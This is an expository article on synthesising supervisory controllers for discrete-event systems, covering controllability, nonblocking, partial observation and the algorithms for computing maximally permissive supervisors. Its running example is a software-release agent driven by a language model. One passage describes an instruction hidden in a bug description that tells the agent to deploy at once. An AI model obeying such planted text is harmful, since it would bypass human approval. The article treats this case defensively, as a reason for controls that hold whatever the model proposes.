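# Synthesising controllers that guarantee a specification for nondeterministic agents

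## What it means to guarantee the behaviour of unpredictable parts

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a device that keeps a system within stated limits. A designer supplies a model of everything the system could do without a controller and a specification of which behaviour is acceptable. An algorithm then either produces a controller that keeps the system's behaviour acceptable or shows that none exists. The subject developed partly in control engineering and partly in computer science. It matters most for systems with parts that nobody can fully predict, such as a machine that may break down, a robot arm that may drop what it grasps, a program that learned its behaviour from data, or a language model that proposes which software tool to run next. The controller chooses, permits or replaces actions so that the whole system's behaviour stays acceptable whatever these parts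 do, although the parts themselves remain unpredictable.

### Events, strings and automata

A discrete-event system changes state only when something happens. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives as examples a customer joining a queue, a machine failing and a communication system transmitting a packet. An *event* is the label for such an occurrence. The simplest models ignore clock time and keep only the order of events, so a *string*, a finite sequence of events, records one run of the system so far. A *prefix* of a string is any initial part of it, from the empty string up to the whole string. A *language* is a set of strings. The strings a system can produce form a language that contains every prefix of its members, since a system that has produced three events must earlier have produced the first two.

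A *finite automaton* describes such a language with a finite set of states, a finite set of events, an initial state, some *marker states* that represent finished or desired situations, and a transition function δ. The equation δ(q, σ) = q′ means that event σ takes the system from state q to state q′. If δ(q, σ) is undefined, σ cannot happen in state q.

*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) uses an office printer and the person who prints on it as an example. It models the person as a two-state machine. In state 0, the events *start* and *stop* can occur without changing the state, and *finish* leads to state 1. In state 1, only *take printouts* can occur, and it leads back to state 0. The person's language therefore includes the string *start, finish, take printouts* but not *start, finish, start*.

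The printer has three states. *Start* takes it from idle to working, *finish* or *stop* takes it back to idle, *breakdown* takes it from working to broken, and *fix* returns it to idle. The *product* of the two automata describes printer and person together, and each of its states pairs a printer state with a person state. A shared event can occur only when both automata can execute it, while an event that belongs to only one can occur whenever that one can execute it. From (idle, 0) only *start* is possible, since an idle printer can neither finish nor stop. From (working, 0) the job can finish, stop or end in a breakdown. After *finish* the pair is (idle, 1). The printer alone could start again, but *start* is a shared event, so the person must first collect the pages. Four of the six pairs can occur.

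### Plant, controller and specification

Control engineers call the system to be controlled the *plant*, and their model of it includes everything it could do without control. A *controller* chooses, permits or replaces actions based on what it has observed. The supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's theory is a controller whose only power is to forbid controllable events. It can forbid *start* but not *breakdown*. Formally, it is a function f that assigns to each string w of past events the set f(w) of events permitted next.

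The plant and controller running together form the *closed loop*. Its language contains the empty string. A string w followed by an event σ is in the language exactly when w is in the language, σ is in f(w), and the plant can produce σ after w. The controller can therefore only remove behaviour from the plant.

The *specification* is the set of acceptable behaviours. It may be a set of forbidden states, an automaton or a formula in logic. In Cai's example, somebody must fix the printer after its first breakdown and sell it after its second. Forbidden states alone could not express this, because the printer is in the same broken state both times. The correct action depends on the past, so the controller needs a memory of whether the printer has broken down before.

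Safety and liveness specifications call for different treatment. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms *safety* and *liveness* in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a precise definition of liveness. The paper treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying execution. For example, it is a safety property that two processes never use the same resource at once, because a violation occurs at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an execution that satisfies it, so no finite observation can refute it. Examples are that a program terminates, or that every request eventually receives service.

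Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the user waits until the job finishes" requires that the user do nothing else before the job finishes (safety) and that the job eventually finish (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the original property, then intersects it with a liveness property that excludes exactly the behaviours that the safety property allows but the original does not.

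*Nonblocking* is related to liveness but weaker. A system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some path leads to a marker state, which represents completion. If the owner of a broken printer can throw it away, and the scrapheap is not a marker state, the system blocks there. But nonblocking requires only that completion stay possible, so a printer that jams on every job and works again after every repair can be nonblocking without ever delivering a page. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) explain the difference formally in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. One can check a safety or liveness property on each run separately, whereas nonblocking depends on the alternatives open at each point of a run.

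### Four things called nondeterminism

"Nondeterminism" covers several situations that are easy to confuse. In the printer, each event leads from a given state to exactly one next state, but which event comes next is left open. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a short history of the field, use the word in this sense, for systems that move by chance or by mechanisms that the analyst has not modelled. Researchers usually say that the environment chooses the next event, where "environment" means everything outside the controller and no intention is implied. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, calls such choices demonic, and his examples are an operating system's scheduling of threads, sensor readings and human input. He contrasts them with angelic choices, which the programmer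 has left open to be made in whatever way serves the specification. Synthesis amounts to settling the angelic choices so that the specification holds whichever way the demonic ones go.

In a different situation, the controller picks an action that has several possible results, so the transition function returns a set of next states. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) gives the example of a robot waiter that tries to pick up an item and either ends up holding it or runs out of battery. Yin and colleagues note that a set of next states can also represent, for example, passengers wandering through a robot's workspace or places whose properties are unknown until the robot gets there. One can often translate this situation into the previous one by splitting the action into a command that the controller issues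 and an outcome event that it cannot prevent.

Hidden state is a separate problem because it can make a deterministic system look nondeterministic. Mamouras considers a program that adds 1 to a whole number x when an observer can tell only whether x is negative, zero or positive. The addition is deterministic, but to the observer a negative x may become zero or stay negative. Heymann and Lin (1998) write in *Discrete-Event Control of Nondeterministic Systems* that nondeterminism in practice often comes from this source, though some systems are inherently nondeterministic and others look so because the model omits their internal activity. They also showed that, conversely, one can turn a nondeterministic plant into a deterministic one by adding imaginary events that the supervisor can neither observe nor prevent. Even so, a controller that observes the outcome of a nondeterministic step can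 respond to it, while one that does not must act in a way that is right for every state the plant might be in.

Finally, the results of an action may follow known probabilities. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states that does not depend on how the system reached the current state. A set of possible results is less informative than a distribution because it does not show whether a failure happens every second time or once in a million.

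### Learned policies and language-model agents

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or in many learning systems a probability to each action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. The designer chooses the reward, but the resulting policy is often a large neural network whose choices nobody can list in advance. One way to handle such a policy is to treat its choice of action as another uncontrolled event and put an enforcer, called a shield, between the policy and the world.

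A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly proposes tool calls, such as running a test or deleting a file, that surrounding software executes. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, model each proposal as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the text the model has received so far, including tool results and earlier refusals. Their example is a software-release agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and deploys. Someone has hidden an instruction in the bug description telling the agent to deploy at once, and Gu and Zhu do not assume that the model will resist it. The tool results and the human approver's decision are also unpredictable.

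### A deterministic controller and its guarantee

A controller can be deterministic even when the agents it controls are not, meaning that it always makes the same decision after the same observed history. For example, the rule "fix it the first time, sell it the second" covers both the case where the printer breaks down and the case where it doesn't, without any random choice. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors* (2020) instead describes a supervisor that computes a set of allowed decisions at each step and picks one at random, so that its choice can't be known in advance. Randomness gives no advantage in keeping a fully observed plant inside a set of safe states, because if every decision that might be picked is safe, the controller can always take the same one in each state.

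A guarantee, in the sense that matters here, is a statement about all runs. Yin and colleagues write it as follows for a plant Σ under a controller C, with φ a specification that one can check run by run:

for every run ρ of the closed loop Σ_C, ρ satisfies φ.

Σ_C has a run for every way the environment's choices could go. One run that violates the specification, however unlikely, makes the guarantee false. The guarantee covers only the runs that the model of the plant allows, so if the model has no transition for a paper jam, the proof does not cover paper jams.

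Testing gives a different kind of evidence, because each test resolves the nondeterminism in only one of a usually infinite number of ways. A system that fails independently once in 333 runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. The failure rate also depends on who chooses the inputs, and someone who writes a hidden instruction does not choose them as a tester would. Gu and Zhu call their device certified because its guarantees rest on proof rather than tests. They prove that, in their model, safety holds for every sequence of proposals and every sequence of environment moves. To apply this result to the running software, they need four assumptions, which require that the model track the software faithfully and that no action or event bypass the device. Testing has an advantage here because it exercises the real system, including the features the modeller forgot.

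A bound on probability lies in between. For a plant with known probabilities, the typical result is that the closed loop satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − ε. This too is a theorem about a model, but it allows some probability of failure, which accumulates over repeated runs. If ε is 0.001 for each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs can be as high as about 63%. But a probability bound is often available when a guarantee over all runs is not. For example, no controller can ensure that a printer never breaks down, but a maintenance schedule might make breakdowns rare.

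Research on automated planning has an intermediate notion called a *strong cyclic* policy, which always leaves a path to the goal. This is weaker than a *strong* policy, which reaches the goal whatever happens. Suppose that the robot waiter can recharge and try again whenever its battery runs out, but the battery may fail at every attempt. No policy is strong in this case, but "recharge and retry" is strong cyclic. It succeeds if we assume fairness, which *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) defines as the assumption that every possible result of an action keeps occurring if the robot keeps trying. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes a strong solution as one that wins against an adversary, and a strong cyclic solution as one that wins against nature. Fairness is a reasonable assumption about a battery but a poor one about an attacker,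 who can arrange for the same bad result every time.

### Around 1980

To use such a guarantee, engineers need a method for finding the controller, and around 1980 those who worked on discrete-event systems had no standard one. As Wonham and colleagues recount, control theory had settled concepts of feedback, stability and optimality, and it served the process industries and the space programmes, but it dealt with systems described by differential equations, which did not suit factories, traffic, databases or logistics. People studied these mostly by simulation, in languages such as SIMULA and SIMSCRIPT, and analysed them with queueing theory, Markov chains and Petri nets, which are diagrams of places and transitions through which tokens move. To design a controller, programmers wrote pseudo-code by hand and alternated between trial and error and informal checking. Computer scientists were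 developing formal languages for describing concurrent processes, but the controller was often not clearly distinguished from the thing it controlled. Ramadge and Wonham remark that intuitive or ad hoc solutions had usually been adequate because the systems had been simple enough.

This is the founders' own account of the gap their theory filled, and they present it as one perspective. They mention an exception in theoretical computer science, where André Arnold and Maurice Nivat published work in 1980 that anticipated the new control theory in several ways. The two groups did not learn of each other until 1992.

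## Controllability and the most permissive supervisor, 1982–1987

Ramadge and Wonham announced the new control theory in a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982). Their full journal account, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), showed how to determine whether a suitable supervisor exists by calculating the largest part of the acceptable behaviour that has a property called controllability. If there is such a part, a supervisor can achieve it; otherwise, no suitable supervisor exists.

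Σu is the set of uncontrollable events, which a supervisor must always permit. Wonham and colleagues explain that the founders avoided the word "controller" because it means a device that forces things to happen in ordinary control engineering.

### The controllability condition

Let L be the set of strings that the plant can produce, let K be a set of strings that the designer wants, and let K̄ be the set of all prefixes of strings in K. Then K is *controllable* if

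K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

K̄Σu is the set of strings formed by appending one uncontrollable event to a string in K̄. Intersecting it with L keeps only the strings that the plant can produce, and the condition requires all of these to lie in K̄. This means that an event the supervisor cannot prevent never takes a run out of the wanted behaviour.

In Cai's model of the office printer, starting, stopping, fixing and selling are controllable events, while finishing a job and breaking down are not. The specification "nobody stops a job by hand" disables only a controllable event, so its language is controllable. The specification "the printer works but never breaks down" is not controllable, because after *start* the plant can produce *breakdown*, and the resulting string lies outside K̄.

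The central theorem is that, for a nonempty K ⊆ L, a supervisor exists whose closed loop produces exactly the strings in K if and only if K is controllable and contains all its own prefixes. To see that controllability is necessary, suppose some supervisor f produces exactly K̄. Take any string w in K̄ and any uncontrollable event σ that the plant can execute after w. Since f must permit σ, the closed loop can produce wσ, so wσ is in K̄, as controllability requires.

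Conversely, if K is controllable, the proof shows how to construct the supervisor. After each w in K̄, the supervisor permits all uncontrollable events and those controllable events σ for which wσ is in K̄. The closed loop never leaves K̄, since the supervisor disables every controllable event that would leave it and controllability rules out uncontrollable ones. Every string in K̄ remains possible, since the supervisor permits each of its events in turn.

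Nonblocking needs one more condition. Write Lₘ for the strings that bring the plant to a marker state, that is, its completed tasks. Ramadge and Wonham showed that, for a nonblocking plant and a nonempty K ⊆ Lₘ, a nonblocking supervisor can make K exactly the set of tasks completed under control if and only if K is controllable and

K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

This second equation requires K to contain every prefix of its strings that the plant marks as a completed task. This is necessary because a supervisor can disable events but cannot change which of the plant's states are marker states. Suppose that "idle" is the printer's only marker state and that K contains only the runs that print two copies. The printer is also idle after the first copy, so the plant marks the one-copy run as a completed task, although K excludes it. No supervisor can produce exactly this K, because it would have to allow the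 first copy in order to reach the second, and it cannot stop the plant from marking the run in between.

### Why there is a largest controllable language

The language the designer first writes down often isn't controllable. The designer can then look for a smaller language inside it that is. There may be many, and it isn't obvious that a best one exists, since each might allow something that the others forbid.

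The union of two controllable languages is itself controllable. Let K₁ and K₂ be controllable, and let w be a prefix of a string in their union. Then w is a prefix of a string in K₁ or K₂; suppose it is K₁. If the plant can follow w with an uncontrollable event σ, then wσ is in K̄₁ because K₁ is controllable, so wσ is also a prefix of a string in the union. The same argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many. The union of all the controllable languages contained in K is therefore controllable, and it is the largest such language. It is called the *supremal controllable sublanguage* of K, written K↑, and the supervisor that achieves it is maximally permissive.

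Cai illustrates the union with a printer that must not break down more than once. One supervisor ensures this by refusing *fix* after the first breakdown, so that the owner can only sell. Another refuses *sell*, allows the repair, and then refuses *start*, because nothing can prevent a second breakdown once the printer is running again. Their union allows both the sale and the repair, and refuses only *start* after a repair. It is safe for the same reason as the two supervisors, and forbids less than either.

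Computing the largest solution also shows whether a design problem can be solved at all. In *On the Supremal Lm-closed and the Supremal Lm-closed and L-controllable Sublanguages*, Ziller and Cury define the problem by a language E that the controlled system must stay within and a language A of tasks that it must at least be able to complete. The second requirement excludes supervisors that are safe only because they block nearly everything. The problem has a solution exactly when A is contained in the largest sublanguage of E that satisfies both the controllability condition and the marking condition. Ziller and Cury also showed how to compute this sublanguage in two stages, first enforcing the marking condition and then controllability, because the second stage preserves the marking condition.

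The existence of a best supervisor depends on this particular setting. In their 1989 survey, Ramadge and Wonham warn that it fails in some extensions of the model, such as those with communication delays or simultaneous events, and it does not hold in general when some events are hidden from the supervisor.

### The algorithm

For finite automata, one can find K↑ by repeatedly deleting states. One first forms the product of the plant and the specification automaton, so that each state records the current states of both. Any event that the plant can execute but the specification rules out leads to a forbidden state. The procedure then runs as follows.

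1. Remove the forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and continue until there are no more.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states reaches a marker state.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the initial state does not survive, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a surviving state.

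This gives the most permissive answer because it deletes only states that any correct supervisor must keep the plant from entering. These include the forbidden states themselves. They also include any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, since the supervisor can't block that event, and any state from which every path to completion passes through deleted states. When the deletions stop, the remaining states satisfy both requirements, so no more need to be deleted.

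Step 4 matters because making a system nonblocking can make it uncontrollable again. Cai gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to pass through several areas to reach a delivery point, with traffic lights that can prevent only some of its moves. An uncontrollable move leads from area C into danger, so the algorithm removes C. Area B leads only to C, so a robot in B can no longer make its delivery, and the algorithm removes B too. But an uncontrollable move leads from area A to B, so the algorithm must also remove A, even though there was a good route from A to the delivery point. The supervisor must therefore keep the robot off that side of the warehouse from the start.

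K↑ is a fixed point of an operator that Ramadge and Wonham define. Given a language J, the operator keeps the strings of K whose prefixes cannot leave J̄ by an uncontrollable event. Applying it repeatedly, starting from K, gives a shrinking sequence of languages, and K↑ is the language at which the sequence stops shrinking.

### A release agent worked through

Gu and Zhu model a software-release agent as a Petri net, and their example can be reduced to a version small enough to solve by hand. The agent may *start* a rollout or *abort* the task, and the supervisor can prevent either. Once a rollout has started, the deployment machinery will *finish* it without further approval. An *incident* may occur at any time before the release is live, and from then on releases are permanently frozen. *Finish* and *incident* are uncontrollable. The specification is that no release goes live after an incident,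 and the task counts as completed when the release is live or the agent has aborted.

The table gives the next state for each event, with a dash where the event cannot occur.

| State | start | abort | finish | incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ready | rolling | aborted | – | ready and frozen |
| ready and frozen | rolling and frozen | aborted | – | – |
| rolling | – | aborted | live | rolling and frozen |
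| rolling and frozen | – | aborted | live after incident | – |

The states "live" and "aborted" are marker states, "live after incident" is forbidden, and nothing further happens in any of the three.

Step 1 removes "live after incident". Step 2 removes "rolling and frozen", because *finish* leads from it to "live after incident", and then "rolling", because *incident* leads from it to "rolling and frozen". No other state has an uncontrollable event that leads to a removed one. In step 3, both ready states can still reach "aborted", so they stay and the algorithm stops. The supervisor has to refuse *start* whether or not an incident has happened, because *start* always leads to a removed state, so the agent can only ever abort.

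"Rolling and frozen" is hopeless even though *abort* is available there, because the supervisor can only permit *abort*, not force it, and *finish* may come first. This would change if the supervisor could force an abort quickly enough. Wonham and colleagues describe a 1994 extension by Bertil Brandin and Wonham in which events have minimum delays and deadlines, measured in clock ticks, and certain "forcible" events can pre-empt the next tick. In such a model, *start* would be safe again if a rollout took at least five ticks and the supervisor could force an abort within one. Its safety in practice would depend on whether rollouts really take that long.

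The supervisor for the one-step rollout meets the specification but is useless for releasing software. Ziller and Cury's lower bound, A, reveals this failure. If A contains the string *start, finish*, the largest achievable language does not contain A, so the design problem has no solution. The fault therefore lies in the deployment mechanism, and no other supervisor could fix it.

The rollout can instead have two stages. After *start*, the machinery prepares the release and reports *staged*, an uncontrollable event that brings the system to a new state, "held". From there the release reaches users only through *go live*, which the supervisor can refuse. An incident can still occur in any unfrozen state before the release is live, and the agent can abort from any state before the end. The system can now reach the forbidden state only by executing *go live* from "held and frozen".

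Step 1 again removes "live after incident". Step 2 removes nothing, because the only event that leads to that state is controllable. Step 3 removes nothing, because *abort* completes the task from every unfinished state. The supervisor therefore forbids *go live* after an incident and permits everything else, including starting a rollout during a freeze, although such a rollout can only end in an abort. A maximally permissive supervisor forbids an action only if no correct supervisor could allow it, and starting a rollout that must be aborted does not violate the specification.

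Finally, suppose the two-step system has no *abort*, so that "live" is its only marker state. Steps 1 and 2 go as before. In step 3 every frozen state fails, because the task could finish from there only through a forbidden release. The algorithm removes "ready and frozen", "rolling and frozen" and "held and frozen", and returns to step 2. It then removes "ready", "rolling" and "held", because *incident* leads from each of them to a removed state. "Ready" is the initial state, so no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. The supervisor that refuses *go live* after an incident is safe, but it leaves the task permanently stuck once an incident occurs. The one-step system without *abort* fails in the same way.

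### The cost of the computation

If the plant has m states and the specification has n, their product has at most mn states, and Ramadge and Wonham's iteration converges after at most mn rounds. They bound the total time by a constant times m²n². For a plant of a thousand states and a specification of ten, that is about a hundred million elementary steps at worst, which is little work for a computer.

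The difficulty is the size of m. A plant made of N machines with k states each can have as many as k to the power N states, since each machine may be in any of its states independently of the others. Ten machines with five states each give 5¹⁰, or about ten million. The square of that number is about a hundred trillion, even before counting the specification. This growth is called *state explosion*. Because of it, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still take time exponential in the number of machines, which is the number engineers work with directly.

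The synthesised supervisor can also be larger than necessary. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a maze of five rooms in which a cat and a mouse must never meet and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor can close every door but one. The animals have 25 joint positions, but after simplification the supervisor has only two states. Once either animal leaves its room, the other stays shut in, and if the mouse is the one that left, it may visit only rooms from which it can get back. Finding the smallest supervisor is NP-complete in general, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Ramadge and Wonham did not consider this a great loss, because they thought a supervisor with a clear structure was usually more valuable than a minimal one.

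### Modular, hierarchical and symbolic remedies

The most natural way to avoid a huge product is to build a separate supervisor for each requirement and run them side by side, permitting an event only when all of them permit it. Ramadge and Wonham tried this on a small factory. Two machines put parts into a buffer with three places, and a third machine takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, it must not be empty when the third machine tries to take a part, and there are rules about which machine to repair first. A single supervisor for all these requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions, which Ramadge and Wonham describe as "too many to display here".

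The modular solution consists of four small supervisors. One prevents overflow by tracking the number of empty places in the buffer minus the number of feeder machines at work, and prevents another feeder from starting when the result is zero. It must reserve a place before a machine starts because it cannot stop the machine from delivering a part it has begun. Another supervisor counts the parts in the buffer and prevents the third machine from starting when there are none. The remaining two enforce the repair rules. Together the four permit exactly what the 96-state supervisor permits, and an engineer can read them.

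Combining supervisors always works for safety requirements alone, because the intersection of controllable languages that contain all their own prefixes is again controllable. But the combination can block even when each supervisor alone does not. Suppose one supervisor prevents the tests from running until the security scan is done, and another prevents the scan from running until the tests are done. The release can be completed under either supervisor alone, but nothing can begin under both. Ramadge and Wonham call two languages *nonconflicting* if, whenever they share a prefix, they also share a completed string that extends it. They proved that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together exactly when the sets of tasks they allow are nonconflicting. Modular design therefore requires checking the behaviour of the whole system for conflicts, and Wonham and colleagues concede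 that in general this effort is again exponential.

The structure of a problem can make synthesis easier. Suppose that several independent components share a resource that at most k of them may use at once, and that the supervisor may coordinate them but must leave each able to do everything it could do alone. Ramadge and Wonham report a method that solves this problem in time polynomial in the number of components. But they also report that if the components share even one event, and so are no longer independent, no polynomial-time algorithm exists without further restrictions.

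Hierarchical supervision reduces the model rather than the requirement. A high-level model, meant for a "manager", keeps only the significant events of the detailed plant. One computes a supervisor for this smaller model and carries out its decisions in the detailed plant. The high-level model may leave out a distinction on which a decision depends, and the detailed plant then does not behave as predicted. Adding detail to the high-level model can repair this, but according to Wonham and colleagues, the repaired model can end up even larger than the plant.

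Symbolic methods store the same model more compactly. Instead of listing every state in a set, the program stores a formula that tests whether a given state belongs to it. Wonham and colleagues compare this to writing the number 123 in three digits instead of 123 strokes. The usual data structure is the *binary decision diagram*, a graph that represents a yes-or-no function of many variables and merges the parts that repeat. If a system is regular, its diagram can be tiny even when the number of states is enormous. Without that regularity the diagram can grow very large, so the method makes many large problems tractable but is still exponential in the worst case.

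Combining the ideas has let the theory handle considerably larger systems than the ten machines that were once too many for it. One approach splits the plant into subsystems, gives each its own supervisor, and adds coordinators computed from simplified models to prevent blocking. Wonham and colleagues report that it handled a standard test problem, the Production Cell, with about 10⁸ states, and that under certain technical conditions on the simplified models the result is as permissive as a single supervisor would be. Another method, *supervisor localization*, distributes an existing supervisor's decisions among the machines, so that each machine controls itself and receives information only about the events it needs. The overall behaviour stays the same, but the original supervisor has to be computed first.

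### Reception and use

Wonham and colleagues recall that responses to the theory ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought that applying finite automata to engineering was trivial or nothing new, and control engineers thought automata impractical or irrelevant. An anonymous reviewer for a leading journal wrote, "Finite automata have no place in control engineering." The third journal to receive the main paper accepted it, as a supposed contribution to optimal control. This account comes from the people whose paper was rejected, but the complaint about practicality had some basis in the 1980s, given how state explosion hampered the first industrial attempts.

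Three decades later, in 2018, Wonham and colleagues counted few realistic industrial applications. Early ones included an automated assembly line in Grenoble and a call centre for telephone directory enquiries. The largest was the system that moves the patient's table in a magnetic resonance scanner, for which engineers synthesised control from a model with over six billion states. A more recent case was a canal lock at Tilburg in the Netherlands. Computer scientists had also begun to use the methods to keep a program's threads from waiting for each other forever.

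Wonham and colleagues attribute the small number of applications partly to control engineers' lack of practice with automata and, more seriously, to the lack of industrial-strength software suited to engineering design. Ramadge and Wonham had also admitted in 1989 that, although their algorithm takes the desired behaviour K as an automaton, they had not addressed the practical problem of obtaining that automaton. For the release agent, the specification was a single forbidden state. But for a scanner or a lock, somebody has to turn pages of requirements into automata before the algorithm can run, and an error in that translation leads the algorithm to produce a supervisor that provably enforces the wrong behaviour.

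## Control when some events cannot be seen, 1988 onward

The supervisors described so far see every event. In practice, a sensor may be missing or a component may change state without reporting it, so the supervisor has to decide from an incomplete record. An event is *observable* if the supervisor sees it, and hidden otherwise. Whether a supervisor can see an event is separate from whether it can prevent it. For example, a caretaker who can lock a back door may not know whether anyone used it while it was open.

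### Observation as a projection

Ramadge and Wonham model observation by a *projection* P, which erases the hidden events from a string and keeps the others in order. If *incident* is hidden, P turns *start, incident, staged* into *start, staged*. If P gives the same result for two strings, the supervisor cannot tell them apart and must permit the same events after both. A more general map, called a mask, can also make two different events appear the same, but Wonham and colleagues note that problems with masks are equivalent to problems with projections.

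In 1988 Feng Lin and Wonham, and separately Randy Cieslak and three colleagues, published the condition that such a supervisor needs. With L, K and K̄ defined as before, K is *observable* if, for all strings s and s′ in K̄ that look alike and every controllable event σ,

if sσ ∈ K̄ and s′σ ∈ L, then s′σ ∈ K̄.

Two histories that look the same to the supervisor must therefore never require different decisions on a controllable event. The central theorem is that, for a nonempty K ⊆ L that contains all its own prefixes, a supervisor that sees only P(w) can make the closed loop produce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

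Observability is necessary because a supervisor that permits σ after s also permits it after every s′ that looks like s. If the plant can execute σ after s′, then s′σ occurs in the closed loop and so must be in K. Conversely, suppose K satisfies both conditions. After seeing a record w, the supervisor permits all uncontrollable events and each controllable event that keeps at least one history matching w inside K. Observability ensures that no such event takes another matching history outside K.

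### A hidden incident

When incidents were visible, the supervisor for the release agent with the two-step rollout and the option to abort refused *go live* only after an incident had occurred. If incidents are hidden, the supervisor cannot distinguish *start, staged*, which leads to "held", from *start, incident, staged*, which leads to "held and frozen". The specification allows *go live* in the first state but forbids it in the second, so the supervisor must always refuse it, and the agent can only abort. The behaviour that the earlier supervisor allowed is still controllable but no longer observable.

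A status check does not solve the problem. Even if the machinery can report *clear*, an observable event that is possible only if there has been no incident, a hidden incident can still occur between *clear* and *go live*. The strings *start, staged, clear* and *start, staged, clear, incident* then look the same to the controller but require different decisions. The system would have to report incidents as they happen, or check and release in a single step that no incident can interrupt.

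### Why there may be no best supervisor

With full observation, the union of two controllable languages is controllable, so a best supervisor exists. The union of two observable languages is not always observable. Suppose an agent can edit a configuration file (event u) and release a product (event c), but must not release after an edit. The supervisor can block either event but cannot see edits. The plant can produce the empty string ε, u, c and uc, and the specification forbids only uc.

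One correct supervisor permits the edit and refuses the release, which gives the language {ε, u}. Another does the reverse, which gives {ε, c}. Their union, {ε, u, c}, contains no forbidden string, but no supervisor can produce it. This is because the record is empty both before the agent acts and after it edits the file, and *release* is acceptable only in the first case. The designer has to choose between two supervisors, each of which allows something the other forbids.

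Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call observability "myopic" because it compares only histories within the language under test. The language {ε, c} is observable because it does not contain u, the history that would cause the conflict. Adding {ε, u} includes u and creates the conflict. Papers on partial observation therefore often use "maximally permissive" in a weaker sense, to mean that no other correct supervisor is strictly more permissive, which is true of both supervisors in the example.

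When some events are hidden, there may be no best supervisor, even if the supervisor can force events. In the one-step rollout, *start* became safe if the supervisor could force an abort quickly enough after an incident. If incidents are hidden, it would have to force an abort after every *start*. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, study supervisors whose only power is to force events. A forced event pre-empts everything else the plant could do at that moment, so forcing an event that one possible history requires can cancel harmless events in another. Tong and Cai define a condition, forcing consistency, that is necessary and sufficient for a supervisor to achieve a given language exactly. They show that this condition may not hold for a union of languages even if it holds for each of them, whereas the corresponding condition for full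 observation is preserved under unions.

### Normality and relative observability

One remedy is to demand a stronger condition that does survive unions. A language K that contains all its own prefixes is *normal* if

K = L ∩ P⁻¹(P(K)),

where P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like some string in K. If K contains one history, it must contain every history of the plant that looks the same. The record alone then shows whether a run is still in K, so normality implies observability. A union of normal languages is normal, since each history in it brings its look-alikes from the language it came from. There is therefore a largest controllable and normal sublanguage, and Wonham and colleagues say that one can often compute it in practice, although the worst-case cost is exponential.

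In the editing example, the largest normal sublanguage is {ε, u}. It has to contain u because u looks like ε, and it cannot contain c because it would then have to contain uc. Normality thus settles the choice in favour of the edit, since a supervisor restricted to normal languages can never refuse a hidden event. This restriction can rule out supervisors that would work. If the specification forbade the edit, the largest normal sublanguage would be empty, although a supervisor could withhold permission to edit.

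Ramadge and Wonham's guided track is a less artificial example of this loss. Two vehicles travel from station A to station B along four one-way sections and must never occupy the same section. Stoplights can hold a vehicle before sections 1, 2 and 4, but no detector registers a vehicle passing from section 1 to section 2. The acceptable behaviour has 30 states, and the largest controllable and normal part of it has 26. The resulting supervisor holds the second vehicle at A until the first enters section 4, and never uses the light before section 2. A supervisor that used this light could let the second vehicle into section 1 as soon as the first had entered section 3, and hold it there.

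Requiring normality is no more restrictive than requiring observability when the supervisor can see every event that it can prevent. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) notes that the two properties are equivalent in that case. This applies to the release agent with hidden incidents, because *incident* is uncontrollable and all the controllable events are visible. The agent therefore has a best supervisor, which prevents every *go live* and permits everything else.

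For plants with events that are controllable but hidden, Cai and colleagues proposed *relative observability*, which lies between observability and normality. They fix a reference language C that contains K and compare all look-alike histories in C̄, including those that K leaves out. For all strings s and s′ that look alike and every controllable event σ, the main requirement is that

if sσ ∈ K̄, s′ ∈ C̄ and s′σ ∈ L, then s′σ ∈ K̄.

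A second, similar requirement is that if K accepts one completed task, it must accept every completed task in C̄ that looks the same.

The property is preserved under unions because C is fixed. If sσ is in the prefix closure of a union, it is in the prefix closure of one of the languages. That language satisfies the condition for every string s′ in C̄ that looks the same as s, so its prefix closure also contains s′σ, and so does the union's.

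In the editing example, with C = {ε, u, c}, the language {ε, c} fails because u is in C̄ and the plant can produce uc, while {ε, u} passes. The method therefore rejects a correct supervisor, the one that permits only the release, and this is how it reaches a unique answer. If edits are forbidden altogether, C becomes {ε, c}, which passes. The supervisor then blocks the edit but allows the release, whereas normality permitted nothing in this case.

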